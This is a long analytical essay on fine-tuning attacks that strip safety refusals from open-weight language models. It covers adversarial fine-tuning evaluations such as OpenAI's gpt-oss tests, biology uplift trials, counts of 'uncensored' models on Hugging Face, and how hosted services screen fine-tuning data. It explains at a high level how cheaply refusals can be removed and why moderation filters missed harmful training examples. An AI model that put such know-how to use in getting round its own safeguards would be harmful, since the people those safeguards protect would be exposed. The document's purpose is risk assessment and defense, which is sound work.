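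The essay contrasts nonproliferation, which tries to limit the number of people who have powerful AI, with resilience, which prepares society in advance to limit the damage when something goes wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor mostly opposed nonproliferation, in which they included curbs on fine-tuning. They argued that a society relying on such controls would be badly exposed if someone leaked the weights or a safeguard failed. They preferred to strengthen defenses that already work against human attackers, such as email filters and checks on people who buy biological materials. But they acknowledged that some of their proposals, including support for open releases, could make a superintelligent AI harder to control, and told policymakers to be ready to change course.

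Defenses outside the model take time and money, and the people who must provide them often don't profit from the model. Email filters, for example, took a couple of decades to become fairly good. In their 2024 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor conceded that such defenses impose a great cost on the rest of society and that the law had no way to make developers pay their share.

According to the 2025 essay, automated searches for software flaws tend to favor defenders, who can examine their own code first. This helps only if they can also fix the flaws before attackers exploit them. A year later, the Cloud Security Alliance's *The "AI Vulnerability Storm"* (2026) warned security managers that AI was sharply reducing the time between a flaw's discovery and its exploitation, and that traditional patching had limited ability to keep up.

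In April 2026 Anthropic used a model's test results much as Narayanan and Kapoor had recommended. Tripathi's *Securing Businesses in the Post-Mythos World* recounts that the company announced Mythos Preview could find and exploit vulnerabilities much faster than the most skilled people. Anthropic withheld the model from the public and on the same day started Project Glasswing, which uses its abilities to secure critical software. The warning was useful partly because Anthropic still controlled the weights. If it had published them that day, attackers and defenders would have started using the model at the same time.

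Defenders' head start may be short. In July 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute estimated that the leading released models were four to seven months behind the best closed models in cyber capabilities (cited in Hedlin, 2026, *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*). If the same lag applied to Mythos Preview, a model comparable to it would have become available to download sometime between August and November.

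*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), an essay in Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter, accepts that attackers can move faster than businesses because they need not wait for an organization to adopt a new technology. It also accepts that governments have been reluctant to invest in resilience. It treats voluntary evaluations before deployment as a relatively modest measure that could, if done well, give defenders more time. It warns that governments that do not invest in resilience may be forced into more burdensome and less effective restrictions.

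In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced a nonprofit research organization to work on these questions. They expect models to keep improving quickly and highly capable ones to remain widely available. They describe alignment as one part of a broad portfolio of defenses, a milder position than the 2023 advice not to rely on it against catastrophe, but they still consider resilience the most neglected part and want it to become central.

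## The case for testing models in modified form

Other researchers concluded from the fine-tuning results that developers should test more, including the versions of a model that other people could make. If anyone can remove a model's refusals for a few dollars, the developer can remove them first and measure what the model can then do. The developer can also train the model further for a harmful purpose, as a capable attacker would, and test that version. Such adversarial fine-tuning tests estimate the worst that others could do with a model.

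### What the 2023 plans said about modified models

In May 2023, months before the October papers, Shevlane and colleagues had recommended that evaluators bring out a model's hidden abilities, by fine-tuning it if necessary. Their example was GPT-3, which had existed for many months before researchers showed that getting it to reason step by step significantly improved its performance. They also wanted evaluation to continue after release, because users would find applications that nobody had foreseen. Developers, they said, should be ready to adjust or end a deployment at any time. But the changes they wanted tested after release were the developer's own updates, and a developer can end a deployment only if it hosts the model.

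Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* took effect on September 19, 2023, about two weeks before Qi and colleagues published their results. It sorts models into safety levels by what they can do. A model reaches the third level if access to it would substantially increase the risk of a deliberate catastrophe, or if it shows early signs of being able to replicate on its own. The policy counts both what the model can do immediately and what it could do after improvements, including fine-tuning, that cost less than 1% of its total training cost.

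The attacks cost much less than that allowance. By Gade and colleagues' estimate, 1% of the cost of pretraining the 13-billion-weight Llama 2 would be about $5,500, and they removed its refusals for less than $200. Under a rule like Anthropic's, refusals that an attacker can remove so cheaply cannot keep a dangerous model at a lower level.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) followed on December 18. OpenAI planned to score each model's risk twice, with and without its safeguards. For the score without safeguards, it would test base models and versions fine-tuned for the particular misuse, to cover the worst case it knew of. But the rule for deployment required only that the score with safeguards be medium or lower. That makes sense for a model that OpenAI hosts. When a model's weights are released, however, an attacker can remove the safeguards, so the score without them is the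 better guide.

### Why testers remove the refusals first

A cautious tester assumes that an attacker's modified version of the model will answer every harmful request, and measures what share of the answers would help the attacker. The tester then trains the model further to see how high that share can go.

Testing a modified version of the model is useful whatever the result. If the modified version is still too weak to help with serious harm, the developer has a reason to release the weights that does not depend on refusals. If it is dangerous, the developer learns that only refusals kept the original model from helping with serious harm, and that they will not last once the weights are public.

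Testers who rely on clever prompts to get past a model's refusals may miss abilities that a change to the weights would bring out. Zora Che and colleagues made this argument in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025). Tampering here means changing the model itself, by fine-tuning it, editing its weights or altering its internal calculations as it runs. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) cites the paper for the point that tests with prompts give only a lower bound on a model's worst behavior, while simulated tampering gives a tighter upper bound.

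The results of testing a modified model can fairly be called an upper bound on what people could get out of the original with prompts alone, since tampering is usually more powerful than prompting. The term is too strong for attackers who can change the weights, because they may find a modification that the testers did not try.

### How OpenAI tested gpt-oss

In August 2025 OpenAI released the weights of gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) acknowledges that determined attackers could fine-tune the models for harm and that OpenAI could not add safeguards or revoke access afterward. Before the release, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, fine-tuned the larger model to make it as dangerous as they could. Other developers had estimated the possible harm from recent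 open releases by reporting how often the model refused unsafe requests. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues accepted the critics' main point, that a key flaw of this method is that it tests only the released version.

By then, OpenAI's framework tracked three kinds of dangerous ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Wallace and colleagues tested the first two, focusing on biology in the first. They left out self-improvement because the model was far below the level of concern and a modest amount of further training was unlikely to bring it there.

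Testers must then decide which kind of attacker to imitate. Wallace and colleagues assumed one with technical expertise, strong training infrastructure, access to specialist data and a computing budget of at least $1 million, but unable to build a comparable model from scratch. That budget is about 4,000 times what Zhan and colleagues spent attacking GPT-4. At an assumed price of $2 per processor-hour, $1 million would buy 500,000 hours, or 24% of the 2.1 million that OpenAI used to train gpt-oss-120b. That share is far above the 1% in Anthropic's policy.

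Wallace and colleagues first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which cut refusals to almost zero and preserved its general ability. They then trained one version on biology tasks with a web browser and another on 264 hacking exercises, using the same reinforcement learning system that OpenAI uses for its reasoning models. To keep the results meaningful, they reserved the hardest exercises for the final test and blocked websites that contained solutions.

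The researchers compared the scores with those of human experts where they could, and with those of OpenAI's hosted model o3 and three Chinese models with released weights: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. For biology, they used a version of o3 without refusals to approximate what an attacker could get from it by evading its safeguards.

Finally, the developer needs a rule that connects the scores to a decision. OpenAI wanted to know whether a modified gpt-oss could reach the level its framework calls High. In biology, a High model gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat, beyond what they could get otherwise. OpenAI was treating a newer product, ChatGPT Agent, as High, but it had judged o3 to be below that level, so a modified gpt-oss that was weaker than o3 would also be below it. OpenAI also asked whether the release would significantly advance the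 biological abilities of models that anyone could download.

### What the modified versions could do

The table shows how the version trained for biology compared with human experts on OpenAI's four main tests.

| Test | Expert score | Modified gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| Long written answers about creating biological threats | About 20% | Above the experts |
| Multiple-choice questions on practical know-how | 63% (80th percentile), 80% (experts' most common answers) | Between the two |
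| ProtocolQA: finding errors in published laboratory procedures | 54% | Below the experts |
| TroubleshootingBench: finding errors in unpublished procedures | 36.4% (80th percentile) | Below the experts |

On the long written answers, the shipped model scored about 0% because it always refused. An evaluator who tested only that version would have recorded no ability on questions where the modified version beat the experts.

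In the paper's comparison with o3, the modified version was one point better on the multiple-choice questions and worse on the other three tests. In the model card, which used the final release instead of a near-final version, o3 came first on the multiple-choice questions too. On four further tests run with SecureBio, a nonprofit concerned with biological risks, the modified version's average was about the same as o3's. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the results and concluded that even after this training gpt-oss-120b did not reach High in biology or cybersecurity. The conclusion is plausible, but in biology the modified version was not far behind o3, which OpenAI used as its safe reference.

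The modified version of gpt-oss was generally the strongest in biology among the models with released weights, but on most tests another of these models already scored close to it. On SecureBio's tests, it was about three to five points ahead of DeepSeek R1 with a browser. Wallace and colleagues did not fine-tune the other models for harm, so the comparison underestimates what an attacker could get from them and overstates how much of an advance gpt-oss was. They concluded that the release might add a small amount of new biological risk, and the findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model.

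The training improved the model's hacking ability much less. Its score on professional-level exercises rose slightly, but by too little to distinguish from chance, and o3 remained ahead. No model completed any of five simulated attacks on computer networks without hints. The released gpt-oss had never refused the hacking tests, so removing its refusals changed nothing. Most of its failures came from general weaknesses in carrying out long tasks, such as managing time badly or giving up too early. The researchers tried three other approaches, none of which added more than four percentage points. They estimated that the model would need 367 tries per exercise to solve 75% of the professional set. An attacker might be able to make that many when searching public code for flaws, but probably not when trying to stay unnoticed inside someone's network.

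Most of the improvement in biology came from removing the refusals and adding the web browser. This fits the idea that an attacker can make a model willing to help with very little effort and has to work much harder to make it more able. But the evidence comes from one model, which OpenAI had already trained extensively, and Wallace and colleagues had only a fairly small amount of specialist data.

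### What outside reviewers could check

OpenAI asked three outside parties to review the method before the release: SecureBio, the computer scientist Daniel Kang and METR, a research nonprofit that evaluates AI models. They made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 that the reviewers marked as urgent. For example, it added a test whose questions were not available online. It declined to apply one technique for improving performance across all the tests because it expected little benefit.

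METR (2025) published its own account of the review that October. It had made 17 of the recommendations, of which OpenAI counted nine as adopted and METR's table lists eight. The review did lead to corrections. For instance, an early version of ProtocolQA had overstated the models' performance, and OpenAI fixed it and reran all the models.

METR's review was narrow. It could recommend only steps that OpenAI could carry out within 14 business days using data it could obtain. METR did not assess whether OpenAI should release the weights, and nobody asked it to consider attackers with more resources than OpenAI had assumed. It worked under a nondisclosure agreement that gave OpenAI the right to approve its report. METR says this did not alter its conclusions, though at OpenAI's request it removed a reference to differences between the draft and the published paper.

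METR's main unresolved concern was how OpenAI decides whether to rate a model as High. It had asked OpenAI for clear criteria, such as which expert scores the model would have to exceed. OpenAI replied that it makes a holistic judgment, and later said that it has internal thresholds for biology and chemistry, set in advance. It did not share them or the reasoning behind them. METR pointed out that o3 had already beaten the experts on three of four biology tests, so a great deal seemed to depend on the fourth, ProtocolQA. Outsiders can therefore examine how OpenAI trained and tested the modified model, but they cannot check whether its thresholds are right or whether it applied them correctly.

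### A test is only as strong as its simulated attacker

An adversarial fine-tuning test gives a much better estimate of the worst case than a test of the shipped model, but the estimate is still a minimum. Someone with better data, more money or a later method may succeed where the testers failed.

Wallace and colleagues listed several reasons their tests might have fallen short of what an attacker could achieve. Their training data did not cover all the relevant skills, and their software for running the model was simple compared with systems that split a task among several copies. An attacker might also gain more by adding knowledge through further pretraining. Even unchanged, released weights can become more useful as people connect them to better tools. Shevlane and colleagues had warned that a model might one day use other models that did not exist when it was tested.

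Fine-tuning is only one kind of tampering. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) lists others, including deleting some of a model's weights, merging it with another model and training a new model on its outputs. A safeguard that survives one attack can fail against another, and small choices in how testers run an attack can change the result. Nobody can test every combination of attacks and settings, and researchers do not yet know which ones a good test must include. Casper and colleagues add that existing toolkits cover only some kinds of attack, which makes results from different groups hard to compare or trust.

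Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, proposes that testers describe the attacker in detail before they begin, much as medical researchers register the plan of a trial. The description would cover the attacker's technical skill, knowledge of the field, organization, infrastructure, money and time. A developer could then report that it found no serious danger from that kind of attacker, and readers could judge whether it was the right kind to worry about. This would prevent a developer from choosing a weak attacker without readers knowing, though it would not make the test itself stronger.

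Evaluators may also need to assume an attacker stronger than the person who eventually does the harm. As Tse and colleagues point out, a skilled team can remove a model's safeguards and publish the result for anyone to download. The relevant budget is then the publisher's. METR gave an example that OpenAI's assumptions did not cover, in which a biology start-up might retrain gpt-oss extensively for legitimate work and release the new weights, which others could use for harm.

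On a more skeptical reading, this kind of testing will never provide the assurance a release decision needs. Zhang quotes David Krueger, a machine learning professor, who told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that current tests can show an AI system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe." The same month, Anthropic acknowledged that even after extensive evaluation, it could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6, a hosted model, could help moderately resourced state programs develop weapons of mass destruction. As models improve, more tests will probably be inconclusive. This is a bigger problem for a developer about to publish weights, who has to decide once, than for a company that hosts its model and can add safeguards later.

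Thorough testing is also hazardous, since the testers have to build the dangerous model. Shevlane and colleagues compared the most advanced work of this kind to gain-of-function research, in which virologists make a virus more dangerous to study it. They warned that the training data and techniques could help attackers. OpenAI accordingly withheld its modified versions and only outlined its methods. That was a sensible precaution, but it prevents other researchers from repeating the test to see whether they could elicit more capability from the model.

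### Safe compared with what?

OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss depended partly on how much risk the release would add. By that reasoning, withholding the model would have achieved little if attackers could get nearly the same help from Kimi K2 or Qwen3 Thinking.

Anthropic's 2023 policy measured risk against search engines and textbooks. It excluded other companies' language models from the comparison to avoid a race to the bottom. If another company's model posed a catastrophic risk, that would not make it acceptable for Anthropic's model to pose one.

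The two baselines can lead to different decisions from the same test results. Suppose each new open release scores three points higher on a biology test than the best one before it. Every developer could truthfully say that its model added little, and a noisy test might not even detect the difference, but after ten releases the score would be 30 points higher. Wallace and colleagues recognized this danger and advised developers to consider the absolute risk as well. OpenAI did so by asking whether the model reached High, but that threshold is unpublished, so outsiders can verify only the comparison with other models.

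### Few developers report such tests

Casper and colleagues examined the documentation of ten widely downloaded families of language models, each from a different organization, released between January and October 2025. Only OpenAI reported testing its model under tampering. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and the other four did not mention such tests, and neither did the developers of several popular image and video models. Some of these developers may have run tests without reporting them. When Casper and colleagues published their paper in March 2026, they knew of no other frontier model with released weights whose developer had reported adversarial fine-tuning tests before release.

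Cost is one likely reason, since most organizations that publish models cannot imitate an attacker with a million dollars and OpenAI's training system. Competition is another, because a developer that looks harder for danger is more likely to find a reason not to release. Casper and colleagues note that private companies now have limited incentives to develop strong safeguards for the weights they release.

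In November 2026, Tse and colleagues published the most detailed set of expectations so far, a framework produced jointly by Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organization, and Z.AI, a Chinese developer. Z.AI's GLM-4.5 was among the models in Casper and colleagues' survey with no reported tampering tests. The framework applies to open-weight models whose abilities in risky areas approach or match the frontier. Tse and colleagues call worst-case testing under adversarial fine-tuning a necessary step before releasing such a model.

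Under the framework, developers should consider the full range of modified versions that others might make. They should simulate tampering in the areas where it could do the most damage, give auditors full access to the weights, and compare the model with existing tools and hosted models. They should retest the affected parts after any significant change to the training data, training methods or tools the model can use. The closer a model comes to the best hosted models, the more testing it needs, and one that surpasses them should also undergo an outside audit.

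The results then place the model in one of three zones. A developer may publish the weights without restriction only if the remaining risk is broadly acceptable both for the model as shipped and for versions that others have stripped of safeguards or fine-tuned for harm. If the risk is tolerable only with precautions, the developer should release the model in stages or limit access to approved users. If the model crosses a red line, such as a specified level of help with biological threats, the developer should suspend the release.

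Z.AI released GLM-5.3 in stages in August 2026. According to Tse and colleagues, selected security partners first evaluated it in controlled settings, then more users gained access through Z.AI's service, and the company published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. They do not mention tests of fine-tuned versions in their description of the release.

The framework is voluntary and leaves developers much discretion. It describes four kinds of attacker, from ordinary users to groups with resources comparable to the developer's, but does not set a budget for the simulated attack. It also recommends stricter thresholds for released weights than for hosted models, without specifying how much stricter.

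## Whether a model without refusals is a serious danger

Testing modified versions of a model, or withholding its weights, is justified only if a model that answers every request could help someone do serious harm. The 2023 experiments did not settle this, because they measured only whether models would answer. Harris and Zuckerberg disagreed about it in front of the senators in September 2023. Since then, some researchers have tested people on difficult tasks with and without a model's help. Others have counted the modified models available and looked for evidence of what people do with them.

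### Marginal risk

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a research review that drew on more than 100 experts, defines marginal risk as how much releasing a model adds to the risk that existing models and other technologies already pose.

An invented example shows why this matters for refusals. Suppose that 1,000 people attempt the same harmful project. Let b be the share who would succeed with the tools they already have, p the share who would succeed with a model's full help, and w the share of attempts in which the model is willing to help. Anyone the model refuses falls back on the existing tools. The number of extra successes is then

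$$1000\times w\,(p-b)$$

Suppose someone fine-tunes two models, and w rises from 5% to 99% in both, about as much as it did for the largest Llama 2.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Success with existing tools (b) | 2% | 2% |
| Success with the model's full help (p) | 2.1% | 12% |
| Extra successes with refusals in place | 0.05 | 5 |
| Extra successes with refusals removed | about 1 | 99 |

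A refusal test would give the same results for Model A and Model B, both before and after the attack. But the attack leads to about one more success per 1,000 attempts with Model A, and 94 more with Model B.

The answer also depends on what the baseline includes. If people can already download another model without refusals that gives them an 11% chance of success, Model B adds about 10 successes instead of 99. Zhang notes that evaluators often struggle to agree on a baseline. Bengio and colleagues add that a developer has to estimate how a release will change real-world risks, which depends on circumstances it can't observe in advance.

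### The Llama 2 hackathon

*Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access* (Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues, 2023) was an early attempt to find out how a model without refusals could help someone with catastrophic aims. At a hackathon at MIT, 17 people tried to work out how to obtain a dangerous virus. Some knew no biology and others were graduate students in a related field. They had one to three hours and could search the web and question two versions of the 70-billion-weight Llama 2. One was Meta's chat model. The other had been fine-tuned by another developer to answer without refusing, and Gopal and colleagues had trained it further on scientific papers.

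The organizers told participants to make their pretended bad intentions obvious. Even with Meta's imperfect safety training, the ordinary model nearly always refuses openly malicious requests, so it could stand in for a future model with reliable refusals. The modified version stood in for that future model with its refusals removed.

Meta's model almost always refused to help, while the modified version nearly always tried to. None of the participants obtained everything they would have needed, though one came very close. All but one participant said the modified version was much more helpful. Gopal and colleagues concluded that releasing the weights of more capable future models would give many more people the means to acquire biological weapons, however good the safeguards at release. They proposed making developers who release weights liable for any resulting catastrophe and requiring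 them to carry insurance, which would cost more for more dangerous models.

Critics objected that nobody at the hackathon had used only the internet. This is a serious flaw in the study as evidence about marginal risk, because without that comparison the results cannot show that either model was more useful than a search engine. Gopal and colleagues themselves wrote that published sources contain enough information to map out several feasible routes.

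A second problem was that the extra training on scientific papers made the two versions differ in more than their refusals. This matters less, because Gopal and colleagues reported that the training, which cost about $20, had not noticeably improved the model's accuracy or abilities, and that the ordinary model had the same knowledge but refused to provide it.

Critics also questioned how the researchers had determined what information the model could provide. Whenever participants missed an important piece of information, the researchers asked the modified model for it themselves, and it could supply the answer each time. But the researchers knew what to ask, while a novice might not, and might also be unable to tell which answers were wrong. Participants had already lost considerable time to false answers.

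In reply, Gopal and colleagues said they were not claiming that models provide information people could not find elsewhere. They worried that models make a complicated subject easier to understand and a plan easier to judge, and that future models would do this better and with fewer errors. They accepted that current models had arguably not reached the point where open release does more harm than good. Their position is reasonable, but it rests on a forecast about future models. The hackathon confirmed that removing refusals exposes whatever a model knows, but later studies had to test how much that helps.

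### Trials with a comparison group

An uplift study compares how people perform with a model and without one. RAND, an American policy research institute, and OpenAI published two early examples in 2024, both using written tasks rather than laboratory work. According to Bengio and colleagues, the earlier uplift studies found small effects or none, generally not statistically significant. The samples were small, the participants may not have been representative, and the results soon went out of date as models improved. Bengio and colleagues contrast these studies with a more recent trial, in which models without the relevant safeguards gave substantial help on tasks that stand in for acquiring a biological weapon.

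The largest public trial in a physical laboratory found much less. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked alone on five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus. The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use only the internet.

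Four people with models (5.2%) and five without (6.6%) completed the three core tasks. With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 40% and 19%. At the rate they saw in the group without models, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

Other measures suggest the models helped somewhat. The group with models succeeded more often on four of the five tasks, and more of its members got through 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Combining the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because manual skills are easier to learn by watching someone.

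The models in this trial ran without safety classifiers, which are separate programs that screen conversations for dangerous content. Turning off a classifier doesn't remove the refusals trained into the model, so the trial was not a clean test of models without refusals. Hong and colleagues also cautioned against treating their result as a worst case, since newer models make fewer errors and people are getting better at using them.

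Models gave novices far more help with tasks on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices problems from eight sets of biology tests, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with access to models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% range 2.63 to 6.87). On three of the four tests with expert scores, novices with models also beat experts who worked without them. However, the sample was small, with ten people taking the written and multiple-choice tests, each answering many questions, and another 47 doing the programming tasks.

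A person who can answer questions about a procedure may still be unable to carry it out, which probably explains much of the difference between the two trials. Zhang and colleagues also found that the models alone often scored higher than novices using them. Tests of a model by itself, such as most of those OpenAI ran on gpt-oss, may therefore overstate what a novice could do with it.

Safeguards were active in this study, but 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information. The participants were answering test questions, so their requests may have looked more innocent than an attacker's. Still, if refusals barely slowed them down, removing the refusals would not have helped them much.

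This points to a gap in all the studies. If r is the success rate with the shipped model, refusals included, then the most that a model can add to existing tools has two parts:

$$p-b=(r-b)+(p-r)$$

The help people get from a model without refusals consists of the help the shipped model already gives and the further help they get once its refusals are removed. Gopal and colleagues compared the shipped and modified models but had no internet-only group. Zhang and colleagues compared the internet with shipped models, and Hong and colleagues compared it with models that had some of their safeguards turned off. To measure both parts, researchers would need one experiment with three groups, using the internet only, the shipped model, and the model without refusals.

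The harm due to a fine-tuning attack is p − r, which is small if the shipped model was already easy to misuse. That doesn't make the model any safer to release, so a developer deciding whether to release weights should consider all of p − b.

### How many modified models are in circulation

Most people who want a model without refusals can now download one instead of making it. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) gives the most recent detailed count of models on the hosting site Hugging Face whose makers had deliberately removed the safeguards. Between January 2024 and early March 2026, at least 1,055 accounts published 3,471 original modified models. Other people made 8,164 compressed versions, or about 2.4 for every original. These need less memory and can run on ordinary computers.

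The supply grew quickly after a tool that automates the work appeared in late 2025. People published about 89 new originals a month before then, and about 338 a month over the next four and a half months. In May 2026, NPR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* reported that more than 6,000 models on Hugging Face had been modified by just one method, ten times as many as in 2024.

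Copies make it hard to withdraw a modified model. Three accounts produced 52% of the compressed versions that 10a Labs found. One of those accounts has since disappeared from Hugging Face, along with its 936 uploads, but 10a Labs reports that other copies of its models still exist elsewhere.

An earlier study, *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025), identified 11,598 "uncensored" models, close to the total of 11,635 originals and compressed versions in the 10a Labs data. The similarity is a coincidence, because Lin and colleagues counted any model without adequate safeguards, including base models that had never had refusals to remove. The most popular model on their list, with almost 20 million downloads, is the original base version of Mistral 7B. About three quarters of the models they listed were compressed copies.

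These totals are poor measures of how many distinct models have lost their refusals. 10a Labs counted pages on Hugging Face, and the same model can appear on several. It also used a language model to classify the pages, without checking the results against human judgment.

The label "uncensored" also doesn't guarantee that a model will answer. Lin and colleagues tested 84 of the models on their list and found that they answered 69% of harmful requests, compared with 23% for 22 ordinary models. The 69% rate is well below the 99% that Lermen and colleagues had reached with Llama 2. But in a pilot benchmark described by CTC West Point, a terrorism research center, the group Tech Against Terrorism found almost no guardrails on modified models.

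The counts are even weaker evidence of ability. About 41% of the models in the 10a Labs data have between 3 and 8 billion weights, which is small enough to run on a laptop. Such models are usually much less capable than the largest ones available to download, so a thousand new copies of a small model may add less risk than one modified version of a leading model.

### What people do with them

10a Labs also found 1,643 programs on GitHub, a site for sharing software, that used or recommended models without refusals. It classified 25% as openly malicious, meaning designed for purposes such as fraud, hacking or writing malware. The other 75% could be used for good or harm. General chatbots made up 37% of all the programs, and security tools and document-processing software 16% each. Most of the programs seem to have few users. GitHub users give stars to projects they like or want to find again,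 and these programs had about 11,600 stars in total, an average of seven each.

Models without refusals are advertised for sexual content much more often than for crime that requires expertise. Of the models that Lin and colleagues identified, 3,446 advertised sexual role-play and 413 advertised offensive hacking. Some of the role-play involved the sexual abuse of children. The argument about scarce expertise does not apply to such material, because even a small model can write it, and a refusal may be the main thing that prevents it. For these uses, the 2023 measurements of willingness therefore come close to measuring the danger.

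Criminals have also shown interest in models without refusals. Lin and colleagues found 32 listings about them on three underground forums, where experienced users taught others how to build cheap substitutes for commercial criminal chatbots. WormGPT, one of the best-known of these chatbots, reportedly ran on GPT-J, an early base model with no safety training to remove. This example, like the base versions of Llama 2, suggests that fine-tuning attacks were only one source of models for crime, and at first probably not an important one.

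There is less evidence about violence. NPR reported that someone in a chat room for supporters of the Islamic State claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research a bombing. If the claim is true, it shows an attempt to get help, but not whether the answers were correct or better than a web search. Modified models also have legitimate users, including security researchers, and police might use them to simulate attacks.

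Samuel Hunter, a terrorism researcher at the University of Nebraska at Omaha, told NPR he was more worried about encouragement than information. In a demonstration, he had seen modified models respond enthusiastically to a plan for violence, and he feared the effect on an isolated person. Gopal and colleagues had made the related point that people are more likely to attempt something that looks easy and feasible.

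If they are right, the earlier example is incomplete because it keeps the number of attempts at 1,000. Suppose Model A raises the chance of success only from 2% to 2.1%, but leads twice as many people to try. The number of successes would then rise from 20 to 42. The trials with novices cannot measure the change in attempts, since the researchers recruit the participants and assign the tasks.

In *Beyond the Binary* (July 2025), Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel observed that nobody had yet seen widespread catastrophic misuse of released models, and warned against taking this as evidence of safety. I think it is at least some evidence of safety for the models of the time. Versions without refusals had been available for more than two years, and if they had made mass-casualty attacks easy, someone would probably have carried one out. But it is weak evidence about more capable models, or about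 rare attacks that take years to prepare.

A good deal of lesser misuse can also go unnoticed, because no company sees what people ask a model on their own computers. A download count includes people who tried a model once and automated systems that fetched it repeatedly. Even when investigators find a modified model on an offender's computer, they have to work out whether the offender could have done the same without it.

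### As released models catch up

The danger also depends on how capable downloadable models are, and these have been catching up with hosted ones. A 2024 estimate cited by Özcan and colleagues put released models 5 to 22 months behind, depending on the task. By February 2026, according to Bengio and colleagues, the leading released models were less than a year behind on prominent benchmarks. On some tasks there was no gap. James Zhang gives the example of Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model with released weights that set records for searching and browsing the web when it came out in January 2026.

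Removing the refusals adds little to the delay. Gopal and colleagues noted that a version of the smallest Llama 2 model with its refusals removed appeared within two days of the model's release. In 2026, Gizmodo reported that a Palo Alto start-up was offering a model built on GLM-5.3, without many of the usual safeguards, about a month after Z.AI released the original.

Reassuring results therefore go out of date quickly. In 2025 several companies put extra safeguards on new models because they could not rule out through testing that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. If the one-year lag applies to biology, models of similar ability became available to download during 2026, with safeguards that users can remove. The trial by Hong and colleagues used the best hosted models of mid-2025, so its finding of modest help in the laboratory may now be a rough guide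 to what novices could do with a released model. It is a less reliable guide for the models of 2027.

The narrower gap also gives attackers more reason to use a modified released model. When released models were far behind, someone who got past a hosted model's refusals could get much better help than from any model they could download. That advantage shrinks as released models improve, and no company can monitor how someone uses a modified model they downloaded or close their account.

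Once people can download Model B without refusals, however, a second model of the same ability adds almost no extra successes. Most of the added risk therefore comes from the first model released at a new level of dangerous ability, and its developer has the fewest similar releases to learn from.

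## Whether harmful modification can be prevented

If nobody could turn a safe model into a harmful one, the results of testing a model before release would hold for every version people use. Partial prevention would also help, because a developer could rely on those results for any attacker who lacks the resources to remove the safeguards. Prevention is much easier in a hosted service, where the developer runs the fine-tuning, than with released weights, where the attacker has the file that contains the safeguards.

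### Checks in a hosted service

A company that fine-tunes models for its customers can screen the examples they upload, add its own safety examples during training, and test the finished model before anyone uses it. Qi and colleagues examined all three measures when they attacked GPT-3.5 in October 2023.

To study screening, they ran their 100 openly harmful examples through three automatic filters.

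| Filter | Harmful requests flagged | Harmful answers flagged |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's moderation tool | 17% | 21% |
| Perspective | 4% | 17% |
| Detoxify | 6% | 27% |

OpenAI's filter for customers' training data flagged none of the 100 examples. The GPT-4 judge that Qi and colleagues built to score answers gave all of them the worst score, so a much better filter was already possible. But screening requires the company to inspect its customers' data, which may be private or commercially valuable. Screening also can't catch harmless datasets that happen to weaken a model's refusals.

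In the second measure, the company adds harmful requests paired with refusals to the customer's fine-tuning data. Fine-tuning makes the example answers more probable, so these additions move the model back toward refusing. Qi and colleagues tried this with three kinds of customer data.

| Customer's data | Harmfulness rate before fine-tuning | After, with no safety examples | After, with safety examples (number added) |
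|---|---|---|---|
| 100 openly harmful examples | 1.8% | 91.8% | 72.1% (10), 26.4% (50), 23.0% (100) |
| 10 implicitly harmful examples | 0% | 87.3% | 43.3% (3), 40.0% (5), 13.0% (10) |
| Alpaca (benign) | 5.5% | 31.8% | 21.8% (250), 19.7% (500), 22.1% (1,000) |

Adding 100 safety examples to the openly harmful data cut the harmfulness rate by three quarters, but the model still fully answered 76 of the 330 harmful requests, compared with 6 before fine-tuning. With Alpaca, 250 safety examples worked about as well as 1,000. Qi and colleagues had expected the model to remain less safe than the original, because OpenAI had trained the original with human feedback and they were only adding example refusals. They did not study how much the added refusals would reduce the model's usefulness to customers. A company would have to consider this, because it doesn't know how many harmful examples a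 dataset contains and would probably have to add refusals in proportion to the dataset's full size.

The last measure is to test the finished model on a set of harmful requests and withhold it if it fails. Attackers can evade both the screening and this test.

However, an attacker has to get past every check. If screening and the final test each missed 10% of malicious jobs, and their failures were independent, only 1% would get through. Skilled attackers would prepare for both checks, so more of their jobs would succeed. The estimate is more realistic for careless attackers and for customers who damage a model by accident, who aren't trying to evade anything.

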